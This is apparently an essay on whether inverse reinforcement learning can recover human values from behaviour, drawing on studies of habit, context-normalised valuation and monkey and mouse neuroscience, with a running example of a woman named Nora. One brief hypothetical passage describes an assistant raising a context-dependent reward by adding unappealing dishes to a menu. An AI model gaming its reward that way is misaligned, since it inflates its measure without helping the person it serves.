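People may report their values sincerely and still not act on them. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, note that earlier studies found correlations of at most 0.2 to 0.3 between general moral values and specific behaviour. Correlations of that size mean that values explain at most 4 to 9 percent of the variation in behaviour. Their own three studies, on behaviours including volunteering and compliance with Covid-19 measures, also found that general values predicted behaviour poorly.

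Van den Berg and colleagues explain this by the number of steps between a value and an action. A person has to notice that the value applies, judge that it outweighs others, form an intention and carry it out. A civil servant who generally puts fairness above loyalty may refuse to rush through a friend's permit. But if that friend and a stranger were drowning, the same person would save the friend rather than toss a coin. A prediction based only on a questionnaire answer of "fairness over loyalty" would be wrong in the second case, even though the person still values fairness.

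Asking about more specific values should therefore help, and values tailored to the situation did predict behaviour somewhat better. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of research on personal values, is more positive about the link. It reports that values consistently predict behaviour, but only when something activates them.

Weak prediction doesn't refute the view that values are only loosely tied to moment-to-moment choices, because the view implies that values will predict those choices weakly. But this also makes the view harder to test. If Nora says she values thrift but never saves money in any circumstances, we need some other sign that she means it, such as regret after spending or an attempt to change. Otherwise, thrift may just be something she likes to say she values.

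### What observed behaviour can add

Behaviour can also reveal values that people deny having. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. She sincerely says the rules don't matter, but when planning lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she counts her days from sunset. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her former life, because values can survive in how a person divides up the options as well as in how she rates them. A sceptic might call this a habit of thought. Either way, someone who watched Masha plan a week might notice it, even though she probably wouldn't mention it if an interviewer asked for her values.

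Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore keep a role for IRL. They suggest that an algorithm could infer the separate evaluations behind decisions instead of a single reward. They doubt that decisions alone contain enough information for this, and propose using language models to supply the approximate meaning of words such as "helpful". They also accept that habitual actions may involve no values at the time. An observer can still ask whether a habit makes sense given what the person values.

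For Nora, this would mean using her purchases to decide what to ask. If she says she prefers tea but buys coffee on 82 percent of mornings, an assistant could ask about the difference. She might say that she hadn't noticed, or that she likes the routine. The wording matters, because if the assistant began with "you prefer coffee", she might give a fluent defence of coffee, much as participants in the park survey defended opinions they had never expressed.

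## Whether human choice runs on values

When Nora defends her choice of coffee, she could be describing a value that guides her today or one that taught her the routine years ago, or she could be making up a reason on the spot. IRL can recover what she wants now only if some value still guides her choice. If value only shaped the routine, the algorithm would recover what she valued when she learned it, and if value never played a part, the algorithm would return an as-if reward. Experiments on learning and choice help distinguish these possibilities, though the most direct ones intervene in the brains of mice and monkeys.

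### People who repeat their mistakes

Model-free reinforcement learning, which chooses actions using continually updated estimates of reward, is the usual model of how people learn by trial and error. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) tested this model on seven data sets with 594 participants, including children and patients with schizophrenia.

In six of the data sets, participants saw pictures one at a time and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. They received truthful feedback after every press. A block contained two to six pictures, and each picture came up 10 to 15 times. People can easily hold two answers in working memory but not six, so in the larger blocks they have to rely more on whatever slower learning process they have.

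Collins examined which wrong keys participants pressed. Every picture has two wrong keys, and someone who lowers their estimate of a key's value each time it fails should avoid the one that has failed more often. Participants did this when a block had few pictures. With six pictures, the effect disappeared in four of the five data sets that had blocks of that size. In two data sets, participants who were still making mistakes late in a large block even favoured the wrong key they had already pressed more often. Random guessing can't explain this, because enough guessing to produce the pattern would have made participants much less accurate than they were.

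The model that fitted best in every data set combines working memory with a slow process that strengthens whichever key the person pressed. Suppose a key has a strength of 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.1. In ordinary reward learning, a wrong press moves the strength towards 0, to 0.27. In Collins's slow process, a press moves it towards 1, to 0.37, whether the press was right or wrong. Miller and colleagues' habit controller works in much the same way.

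Collins confirmed in a simulation that this process performs at chance on its own. But working memory leads the person to the right key often enough for pressing it to become a habit, and the combination then looks like reward learning. The result also held for 34 people in a version where the correct key was rewarded only 92 or 77 percent of the time, so remembering the last outcome was not enough.

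Suppose an observer sees someone press the same wrong key for the third time. If he assumes Boltzmann rationality, he will raise his estimate of how rewarding that key is to her, even though she is trying to get the answer right. If his model of her planning included limited memory and habit, he could infer her actual goal from the same presses. Collins's result is a clear case of misspecification, but it doesn't show that people choose without wanting anything. The working-memory part of Collins's model depends on outcomes, since people remember which key worked and press it again.

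Collins also does not rule out some slow reward learning. A model with all three processes fit the data worse than hers but reproduced the pattern of errors, and reward learning might contribute more in other tasks.

### More memory than a running average

In Collins's main task, each key was either right or wrong. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues studied rewards that varied in size. Their 862 participants chose repeatedly among four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points, and these amounts drifted over the 150 trials of a block.

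The researchers began with the best standard model they could find. It keeps a running average of each option's rewards, lets the averages of unchosen options fade, and allows for a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. They then replaced parts of it with small neural networks that could learn almost any rule, to see which changes improved its predictions. They fitted each model to 690 participants and tested it on 86 others. Random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

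| What the model uses | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Running averages, updated by a standard formula | 60.6% |
| Running averages, updated by a learned formula | 60.8% |
| The same, with updates that also depend on the other options | 65.4% |
| A separate, richer memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| An unrestricted neural network | 68.3% |

A better formula for the running average made almost no difference, so the problem lay in what the model stored. Part of the improvement came from letting the effect of a reward depend on the other options, which suggests that people judge rewards relative to one another. The rest came from a memory that tracks rewards over several timescales at once.

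One pattern the simpler models missed is how people respond to rising and falling rewards. Suppose one option gives 80 points and then 60, while another gives 40 and then 60. If the standard model's average for each option starts at the first reward and moves halfway towards the second, the falling option ends at 70 and the rising one at 50, so the model is more likely to stay with the falling option. People were more likely to stay with the rising one, as if they expected the improvement to continue.

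An IRL algorithm that assumed running averages would treat this preference as noise, or as a liking for the option itself. The gap between 60.6 and 68.3 percent roughly indicates how much predictable behaviour the algorithm would misinterpret. Some of that gap might reflect differences between people, because a flexible network can adapt its predictions to each participant, but further analyses indicated that these differences didn't account for the main results.

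The study is weaker evidence against value than it may first appear. The winning model drops the gradual averaging, but it still turns larger rewards into larger values and favours options with higher values. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports a similar rule for a four-option task of this kind: the latest reward overwrites the value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drift towards an average of recent rewards. An observer using this planner could still infer that people want points.

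### Teaching signals in people

Models of behaviour can't show which quantities the brain uses, so researchers have also looked for the signals it learns from. If a person learns values, the signal should reflect the difference between the reward they received and the one they expected. If they learn a policy, it could reflect the difference between the reward they received and the one the other option would have given. In that case, someone who wins 60 points and sees that the other option would have given 80 should become less likely to repeat their choice, even if they had expected only 50.

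Li and Daw (2011), in *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update*, found that both the reward participants obtained and the one they missed affected their next choice. The two rewards had opposite effects on activity in the striatum, while the reward participants expected had no such effect. Li and Daw conclude that the signal is better suited to learning habits or relative preferences between actions than to learning a separate value for each action.

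If people learn only in this way, an IRL algorithm can infer from their choices which of two familiar options they favour, but not how either compares with an option from another setting.

Other brain scans support a mixture. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* examined 39 people and found signals suited to learning the value of a situation, as a critic does, and signals for updating the values of individual actions. Both studies correlate brain activity with a model, so neither is conclusive. As Fox and Loewenstein argued, even a policy learner may need expected future reward as a training signal.

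### A habit signal in mice

Researchers can intervene more directly in mice. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. They measured dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn, in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine responded strongly to reward, but in the tail of the striatum it accompanied movement and hardly responded to reward.

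The movement signal behaved like an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its past behaviour predicted that action. In Miller and colleagues' habit equation, this is the term c(a) − H(a). The signal shrank as the mice settled on a response to each sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, which made the same movement less predictable. Making the reward larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on the signal.

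Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice moved to one side in response to a sound. Over the session, the mice became more likely to choose that side. Triggering the release when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The mice also didn't seek out or avoid a place where they received the stimulation, so the stimulation probably didn't change their choices by being pleasant.

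The action signal can't teach an animal the task by itself. A simulated learner that had only this signal kept choosing left and right at random, because it strengthened whatever it was already doing. A learner with only the reward signal mastered the task, and a learner with both mastered it faster.

The real mice showed the same pattern. Blocking neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but the tail's influence on choices began to grow once the mice got more than about 65 percent of trials right. In expert mice, inactivating the tail impaired performance, whereas inactivating another part of the striatum did not. It seems that mice first learn the task through reward and a system driven by repetition then takes over.

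Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025) gives the example of a customer at a sandwich shop, who chooses carefully on the first visit and later orders a sandwich they like by default. An IRL algorithm would infer the right preference from the default order until the customer's taste changed. Greenstreet and colleagues cite evidence that the matching brain region in monkeys retains such associations for more than 100 days without reward.

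This is the best support for the claim that value matters in learning but not in choice, but it comes from small groups of mice trained on a task with fixed rules, and the team is still testing whether habits need the signal. Researchers also disagree about the other half of the system. Value-free accounts usually assign the ventral striatum to the critic, but *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* proposes that it belongs to the actor.

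### Juice and value in monkeys

Research on monkeys gives more support to the view that choice runs on values. In a typical experiment, a monkey chooses between different amounts of two drinks. If it is equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of peppermint tea, the researchers conclude that it values a drop of grape juice three times as much as a drop of tea. This inference is close to IRL with a Boltzmann-rational planner.

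Researchers can then look for neurons whose activity tracks the inferred values. Much of this work concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa describe three groups of cells there. One group's activity tracks the value of a particular offer, another's tracks the type of juice the monkey chooses, and the third's tracks the value of the chosen offer.

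Some of these signals also change with what the monkey wants. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, gave monkeys rewards that they tired of at different rates. The monkeys' choices shifted away from the rewards they had tired of, and the responses of orbitofrontal neurons changed correspondingly. Neurons that responded only to the amount on offer would not have changed this way.

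Hayden and Niv accept that the activity of many neurons tracks value in such tasks, but they argue that these neurons may encode something else that correlates with value. For example, a better offer may also attract more attention or cause more excitement, and recordings alone can't easily separate these from value.

To find out whether the activity affects choice, researchers have to change it. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues did this with three monkeys in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020). In one experiment, two of the monkeys saw two offers in turn, and the researchers passed a strong current through the orbitofrontal cortex during one of them. The monkeys then tended to choose the other offer, apparently because the current disrupted the valuation of the offer on the screen. This happened both in the 29 sessions with current during the first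 offer and in the 25 with current during the second.

A disruption doesn't show that the cells encode value, so the researchers also tried to raise the value of an offer. They couldn't target the cells for one juice, because cells for different juices are mixed together. Instead they used the way these cells adjust to the range of values in a session. Suppose a cell can add up to 20 spikes a second. If the value of the grape juice on offer runs from 0 to 4 and the value of the tea runs from 0 to 8, each extra spike represents 0.2 units of value for grape juice and 0.4 for tea. A weak current that adds one spike a second to every cell should therefore raise the value of tea more than that of grape juice, and shift choices towards tea.

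Across 97 sessions with two monkeys, the weak current did shift choices towards the juice with the wider range of values. The size of the shift correlated with the difference between the ranges, at 0.34 or more. The correlation was at least as high in 31 sessions where the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, so they weren't just defaulting to the juice they chose more often. The researchers also ran pairs of sessions with the same juices and the electrode left in place but with different ranges, and the shift in choices changed as predicted.

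These results largely answer Hayden and Niv's objection. The cells could still be encoding attention to each juice, with extra attention making a monkey more likely to choose it. This attention would have to reflect the amount and type of juice and how much the monkey wants it, adjust to the range on offer, and influence the choice. A signal with all those properties would meet most of the requirements that IRL has for value.

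The cells' firing does not yet represent economic value in the full sense. The cells adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same firing rate can represent different amounts of value in different sessions, and the experiment compared only juices. The experiment also doesn't show where the brain compares the offers. In the published *Peer Review File*, a referee argued that the effects of applying current during the second offer counted against a comparison in the orbitofrontal cortex, and the researchers replied that they didn't claim to settle the question.

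Rodent studies conflict on whether economic choice needs the orbitofrontal cortex. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the medial part in rats and found no effect on their choices between goods. They had earlier found the same for the lateral part. The medial inactivation did disrupt another task, so it had worked. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that switching off the lateral part made mice choose erratically between juices. One possible explanation is that other regions can take over. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists several that also carry value signals and influence decisions.

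In people, the evidence for such a signal comes mainly from brain scans. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews studies in which overlapping frontal regions responded to the subjective value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. In one study, activity tracked the rate at which participants would exchange money for a look at attractive faces. We would expect this if people valued different goods on a common scale, but Hayden and Niv's objection still applies, because nobody changed the signal to see whether choices changed with it.

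Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, who led the monkey research, told WashU Medicine that he thinks the same circuit underlies people's choices between dishes on a menu, careers and even spouses. This is a large extrapolation, since the monkeys were choosing between juices. Their results make it reasonable for IRL to look for a value when someone compares two offers side by side, as Nora might with an unfamiliar menu. They are much weaker evidence about what she does at a counter she has visited a thousand times.

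### Habits in daily life and in the laboratory

Researchers have mostly measured how often people act from habit by asking them. Rebar and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, sent 105 people six prompts a day for a week and asked about what they were doing at that moment. By the participants' own reports, habit had triggered about 65 percent of their actions. Earlier diary studies by Wendy Wood and her colleagues found that about 43 percent of actions were habitual, meaning that people performed them almost every day and usually in the same place.

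These studies measured repetition or a sense of acting automatically. They didn't test whether people would carry on once they no longer wanted the outcome, so they don't show that people choose half or more of their actions without regard to value. In Rebar and colleagues' study, about seven in ten of the actions triggered by habit were also in line with what the person intended. These made up 46 percent of all actions. An IRL algorithm that treated them as deliberate choices would often infer something the person did want. It would be more likely to infer the wrong thing from the other three in ten, which an observer can't identify from repetition alone.

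Outcome devaluation is a more direct test, but researchers using it have struggled to produce habits in people. In a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, participants pressed buttons to earn two kinds of snack and then ate one kind until they wanted no more of it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days kept pressing. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits through longer training, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's result.

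The failures have several plausible explanations. Three days of button-pressing is much less practice than years of buying the same coffee, and people in a laboratory pay attention to what they are doing and usually have time to stop a habitual response. When Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) changed a well-practised rule and made people respond very quickly, the old responses came back. A habit can therefore be present without showing in behaviour, and an observer who sees only unhurried choices may underestimate it.

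Some laboratory tasks may also measure something other than habit. A good measure of habit should be largely independent of working memory, so *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* checked whether people's scores on several tasks were related to it. Most were not. The exception was the two-step task, which estimates how much people plan ahead and how much they rely on past rewards. People with better working memory planned more, with a correlation of 0.41, so a low planning score could reflect poor working memory as much as strong habit.

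### Values some of the time

The difficulty of creating habits in the laboratory is evidence that people use values. People who stop pressing for a snack once they have eaten enough of it are responding to how much they want it now. If people never used values of any kind, it should be easy to find them still pressing after they had eaten enough. Collins's participants were also trying to be right, and the best model of Eckstein and colleagues' participants still based choices on value.

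The idea that values matter only in learning fits the expert mice well but not the monkeys. Ballesta and colleagues randomly mixed trials with and without current, and the weak current changed the monkeys' choices on the trials when it was on, without the monkeys having to learn anything new about the juices first. A person who stops working for a snack they no longer want is also acting on what they want now, not just on what past rewards taught them.

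The evidence therefore favours the view that people sometimes use values, but only in a modest sense of "values". Goal-directed choice in people has much firmer support than economic value. A person can stop pressing for crisps because they know they don't want any more, without assigning crisps an economic value. The monkeys come closer to having economic values, but they were making hundreds of juice choices in each session, and Hayden and Niv's claim is about what the brain does by default.

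An IRL algorithm should then give some choices more weight than others. The mouse results suggest that early choices are better evidence of value than later ones, because habits have had less time to form. But early choices can also be exploratory. Eckstein and colleagues' participants sometimes went through all four options in turn, probably to find out how much reward each gave, and an observer would be wrong to treat every one of those choices as a preference. Nora's first orders at a new café would depend less on habit than her usual coffee does, but she might order some drinks just to try them.

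## What a reward means when people value options relative to context

Even when Nora does choose by value, that value may depend on what else was available when she learned it. Context normalisation means coding an option's worth relative to the other options present or recently seen. One common version, range normalisation, uses the best and worst outcomes in a context:

normalised value = (x − min) / (max − min)

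Here x is an option's outcome, and min and max are the worst and best outcomes in the context. The best option always gets 1 and the worst 0, whether the stakes are cents or thousands of euros. A person who stores values this way can choose well within every context but badly when comparing options from different contexts.

### A 5 that beats a 6

Suppose Nora plays a game for points, which she can exchange for money. One pair of buttons gives 10 and 6 points, and another pair gives 5 and 1. She learns each pair separately, and if she normalises fully, she stores these values:

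10 points: (10 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 1

6 points: (6 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0

5 points: (5 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 1

1 point: (1 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0

When the 6-point button and the 5-point button meet for the first time, she picks the 5.

An observer who saw only the learning phase would see no sign of this. Suppose Nora follows the Boltzmann rule with a β of 3, applied to her stored values, so she takes the better button in each pair about 95 percent of the time. An observer who assumes a β of 1 will infer that 10 points are worth 3 more to her than 6, and that 5 points are worth 3 more than 1. A reward of 0.75 per point fits both pairs exactly. It predicts that she will take the 6 over the 5 68 percent of the time, but she takes the 5 about 95 percent of the time.

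A second observer sees only the test, in which Nora chooses between each button from one pair and each button from the other. She splits her choices evenly between the 10 and the 5, and between the 6 and the 1. She nearly always takes the 10 over the 1 and the 5 over the 6. IRL returns a reward of 3 for 10 or 5 points and 0 for 6 or 1. These rewards again fit her choices perfectly, but they imply that she doesn't care whether she gets 10 points or 5.

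No reward that rises with points can fit both sets of choices. The second observer's odd reward does fit both, but it fails once Nora learns a third pair of buttons, which give 6 and 5 points. Within this pair, 6 normalises to 1 and 5 to 0, so she learns to take the 6. To fit all her choices, a reward based on points would have to rank 6 above 5 for the new buttons and 5 above 6 for the old ones, which no fixed reward can do.

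### Preferring a possible loss to a possible gain

Real people make choices much like Nora's. Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, had 28 people learn about pairs of abstract symbols. In some pairs, choosing a symbol won either 50 cents or nothing, and in others it lost either 50 cents or nothing. Within each pair, one symbol gave the better outcome 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent.

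The participants then chose between symbols from different pairs. They chose the better symbol of a losing pair more often than the worse symbol of a winning pair, even though the first lost 12.5 cents on average and the second won 12.5 cents. This happened only with pairs for which they had seen the outcomes of both symbols during learning, which made it easier to tell how good or bad a pair was overall. The researchers had asked participants to choose in this final test as if money were at stake, though none was.

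Palminteri and colleagues explain the result by proposing that people learn the average value of a pair and subtract it from each outcome, so losing nothing feels like a win in a pair that usually loses money. This helps people learn to avoid losses, because avoiding a loss yields nothing, and a learner that counted only absolute outcomes would get little encouragement to keep doing it. The participants learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to win.

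Subtraction can't explain a preference for small gains over larger ones. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) found such a preference by also varying the stakes, which were €1 for some pairs of symbols and 10 cents for others. The better symbol in a 10-cent pair had a 75 percent chance of paying, so it was worth 7.5 cents on average. The worse symbol in a €1 pair had a 25 percent chance, so it was worth 25 cents. In the final test, the 60 participants chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71 percent of the times it appeared and the 25-cent symbol only 41 percent.

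The normalisation was only partial, because participants learned slightly better when the stakes were higher. The model that fitted best stored a weighted mixture:

stored value = ω × relative value + (1 − ω) × absolute value

At ω = 0 the person stores absolute values, and at ω = 1 they normalise fully. A small weight can reverse a close choice. If we divide Nora's points by 10 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, she prefers the 5 to the 6 whenever ω is above about 0.09.

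The effect also appears outside Europe and among people who aren't university students. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, tested 561 people in 11 countries, including Argentina, India, Iran, Japan and Morocco. In the key test, participants chose between a 25 percent chance of 10 points, which had been the worse option in its pair, and a 75 percent chance of 1 point, which had been the better option in its pair. The first is worth more than three times as much on average, but participants chose it only 33 percent of the time overall, and less than half the time in every country.

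The same people then faced the same choice with the chances and amounts written out. This time about 60 percent chose the better option, so a dislike of risk can't explain the earlier result. An IRL algorithm with a β of 1 would infer from the first set of choices that the better option is worth 0.7 less to people than the other, and from the second that it is worth 0.4 more. Only the way people learned about the options differed between the two sets.

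### Which formula people follow

Divisive normalisation, an alternative to range normalisation, divides each outcome by the sum of all the outcomes on offer. If a context offers 14 and 86 points, divisive normalisation stores the 86 as 0.86. Adding a third option worth 50 points lowers this to 0.57. Range normalisation stores the 86 as 1 in both cases.

In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, Bavard and Palminteri (2023) tested both formulas with contexts of two and three options. Participants did not value the best of three options less than the best of two, and if anything they valued it more, which counts against division. They also preferred a 50-point option that had been the best in its context to one that had been in the middle. But they preferred the 86-point options to the 50-point options that had been the best in their contexts, which full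 range normalisation would not predict.

Range normalisation also overvalued the middle option. It converts the middle of 14, 50 and 86 to 0.5, but people treated that option as hardly better than the worst. The researchers therefore raised the normalised value to a power, which averaged about 3 across participants and turns 0.5 into 0.13. They then ran experiments in which the best option was sometimes visible but unavailable, so people had to choose the middle one more often. People came to value the middle option more, and the researchers needed two powers, one for outcomes people had chosen and another for outcomes they had passed up.

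Asking people what the options were worth did not remove the effect. Participants rated each option from 0 to 100, and a simulation that always picked the higher-rated option almost exactly reproduced their choices. But *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people preferred an option that had been the best in its pair to one that paid $15 more on average. This bias shrank considerably when people were asked during learning to estimate how much money they expected from each option. To find out what Nora values, an assistant might therefore do better to ask what she expects to get from an option than how much she likes it.

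### Stored values, learned policies and goals

Normalised values are only one explanation of these choices. If it is right, Nora wants points but remembers them on a scale that changes from one pair to the next, and an IRL system should undo the distortion and infer that 6 points are better for her than 5. Her choices would not contain enough information for that inference if she normalised fully, because she would store the 10 and the 5 as the same value. If she normalised only partially, her stored values would still reflect some of the difference between the original amounts.

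Policy learning gives another explanation. Nora has learned to press the 10-point button in one pair and the 5-point button in the other. When the 5-point button is paired with the 6-point button, she presses the 5 because she is used to pressing it. If so, an IRL system should infer nothing about how she values 5 points compared with 6, because she never learned to compare them.

The experiments count against the pure form of this explanation. During learning, Palminteri and colleagues' participants chose the better symbol of a winning pair about as often as the better symbol of a losing pair. If they had learned only what to choose, they should have treated these two symbols alike in the test, but they clearly preferred the one from the winning pair.

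A mixture of absolute values and habit does better. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) proposes that people learn absolute values and also become more likely to repeat whatever they have chosen in a given context. This tendency to repeat works much like Miller and colleagues' habit controller. In the example, Nora knows that 6 is more than 5, but she has chosen the 5 many times and the 6 hardly ever.

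Wagner and colleagues first repeated an established experiment with two pairs of options. The chances of reward were typically about 70 and 50 percent in the first pair and about 70 and 20 percent in the second. The better options of the two pairs were equally good, but the one in the second pair beat its partner by more, so it had the higher relative value. People saw both pairs equally often, and 73 percent preferred the better option of the second pair on the first test trial. The researchers then designed a task to separate repetition from normalisation. The chances were 70 and 50 percent in one pair and 70 and 40 percent in the other, so relative value still favoured the better option of the second pair. But a different group of people saw the first pair 50 times and the second 30 times, and 71 percent of them preferred the better option of the first pair, as repetition predicts and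 contrary to relative value.

Their model fitted best in 12 of 15 data sets, including those from the 2018 experiments. This is strong evidence that repetition contributes to the effect, though all the tasks had stable rewards, which favour repetition. If the model is right, an IRL system should subtract the effect of repetition, as in the example of coffee and tea, and treat what remains as Nora's value for points. But participants also gave higher ratings to options they had chosen more often, so the system may subtract some of what they would sincerely say they value.

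The third explanation adds a reward that no experimenter pays. According to Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, people find it rewarding in itself to reach a goal, such as picking the best option available. Their formula is

total reward = ω × goal reward + (1 − ω) × points

where the goal reward is 1 if the option was the best available and 0 otherwise. For simple pairs this can be mathematically the same as Bavard and colleagues' mixture, so telling them apart required a new experiment.

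Fifty people learned about two groups of three options, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. In each group, all three options appeared together 20 times. The middle option of the first group also appeared 20 times with only the worst option, and the middle option of the second group appeared 20 times with only the best. The first middle option was therefore the best available in half its appearances, and the second never was. If 50 points count as 0.5 and ω is 0.5, the first middle option has an average total reward of 0.5 and the second has 0.25. Range normalisation gives them the same value because both groups run from 14 to 86.

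When participants chose between the two middle options, they picked the first 76 percent of the time. They also rated it 56 out of 100 on average, compared with 39 for the second. Molinaro and Collins found the same pattern in a replication and a control experiment.

The result is better evidence against simple range normalisation than for an intrinsic reward. Participants had good reason to choose the first middle option in the 20 trials where it was the best available, and never had good reason to choose the second, so a tendency to repeat past choices predicts the same preference. Wagner and colleagues found that their repetition model usually fitted other data better than the goal model did, but they did not reanalyse this experiment.

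If the goal account is right, an IRL system should infer two rewards, one for points and one for succeeding. In the choice between 6 and 5, both rewards are higher if Nora gets the 6, since it is worth more points and is now the best option. She picks the 5 because she still values it for past successes. The two rewards can conflict when an assistant chooses which pair she will face. She might be happier getting 5 when the other option was 1 than getting 6 when the other option was 10.

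### Letting the reward depend on context

The most direct remedy is to let the reward for an outcome vary with the context. Five points could have a reward of 1 when the alternative is one point and 0 when the alternative is six. This is sometimes right, as in Leibo and colleagues' example of loud speech, which may be welcome outdoors and rude in a cinema. A person who speaks up in one place and whispers in the other isn't making a mistake, and a single reward for loudness would misdescribe them.

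Letting rewards depend on context risks the circularity that Hayden and Niv pointed out. If each of ten options has a fixed reward, the observer has ten numbers to set. The options form 45 pairs, so if an option's reward can differ in every pair, he has 90 numbers to set. He can then fit any set of consistent choices Nora could have made by giving a reward of 1 to the option she chose in each pair and 0 to the other. These rewards don't predict her choice in a pair he hasn't seen.

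A formula such as range normalisation avoids this by fixing in advance how context affects reward. Such a formula can easily grow, as the move from no power to one and then two shows. But Bavard and Palminteri guarded against overfitting by fitting their models to the learning phase and testing them on later choices. An IRL system would need the same kind of test, using choices in contexts it was not fitted to.

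Someone also has to decide what counts as a context. If participants in Molinaro and Collins's experiment had treated each pair on the screen as a separate context, range normalisation would have predicted the same preference as the goal model. The control experiment kept the unavailable options visible to discourage this reading. Outside a laboratory, it is much harder to decide what the context is, because Nora might judge tonight's stew against toast, last week's dinners or what her friends are eating.

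A context-dependent reward can also give an assistant a bad target. If Nora's reward for a meal depends on the other dishes on the menu, the assistant can raise that reward by adding unappealing dishes, without improving what she eats.

### Putting the normalisation in the planner

The observer can instead keep a fixed reward for points and treat normalisation as part of the planner. He then infers that she wants more points and that her memory misleads her when she picks the 5. An assistant that uses this reward will give her the 6.

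The planner has to normalise outcomes as Nora learns about them. If it normalised only the options currently on the screen, it would value the 6 at 1 and the 5 at 0, and would wrongly predict that Nora takes the 6. Bavard and colleagues found that a model that normalised values at the time of choice fitted worse than their mixture, which normalises outcomes as people learn. The observer therefore needs to know which options Nora compared when she first learned about each one, but few records of everyday behaviour go back that far.

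He also needs the right weight, because a small error in this part of the planner can reverse the preference he infers. Suppose Nora's true ω is 0.5. With her points on a scale from 0 to 1, she stores the 5 as 0.75 and the 6 as 0.3, a difference of 0.45. If he knows her β, he can infer this difference from her choices. If he also knows that ω is 0.5, he can calculate that the 6 is worth one point more. If he assumes 0.4, he concludes that the 5 is worth about 0.8 points more.

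Researchers can estimate ω in an experiment because they set the payoffs themselves. The observer in Nora's kitchen is trying to infer the payoffs, and different combinations of weights and rewards can fit her choices equally well. He can't safely use a weight estimated in the laboratory either, because the average differed with what participants saw. When Molinaro and Collins fitted their model to data from 800 people, the average weight on the goal was 0.60 for those who had seen the outcomes of both options and 0.53 for those who had seen only the outcome of their choice.

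### Giving up a common scale

The last remedy is to stop comparing options across contexts. A system could learn that Nora prefers the 10 to the 6 and the 5 to the 1, and leave the other comparisons open. Leibo and colleagues' theory goes further by using no reward, so it has nothing to put on a common scale. Context-dependence is one of the basic facts about human behaviour that the theory is meant to explain, whereas a reward-based model has to add it.

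This remedy avoids a false conclusion about the 5 and the 6, but it leaves an assistant without guidance when someone must choose between options from different contexts. People often want advice on such choices, for example between a good job in a declining town and a mediocre one in a thriving city. The remedy also discards information that people have. Participants in the experiments usually preferred large rewards to much smaller ones from other contexts, and they chose better when they could read the amounts and probabilities. So they had some common scale, even if their memories of past success distorted it.

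Modelling the normalisation in the planner is therefore the best of the three when there is an outside standard for the outcome. In the experiments that standard was money, which shows that choosing the losing symbol was a mistake. Food has no such standard, so if Nora grew up on bad canteen meals and now loves a mediocre restaurant, we can't tell from her visits whether she overestimates the food or really enjoys it more than someone who grew up on better meals would.

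## Whether data can separate habit from value

Watching Nora return to her mediocre restaurant for another year would not tell us whether she overestimates the food or really loves it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They suppose that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so he can predict what she would do in any situation and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so behaviour puts no limit on what the reward could be.

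A planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy is compatible with every reward function. So an observer can learn from behaviour only that the right planner and the right reward together produce the observed policy.

This is worse than the ambiguity between cooking for pleasure and cooking for leftovers, which an observer with the right planner could resolve by watching Nora in a different kitchen. Watching her in another kitchen adds nothing here, because her policy already covers every kitchen. The possible loss is also large. Whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible. If the worst possible assistant would leave Nora 100 units of reward short, every assistant risks leaving her at least 50 short.

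### The simplest explanations

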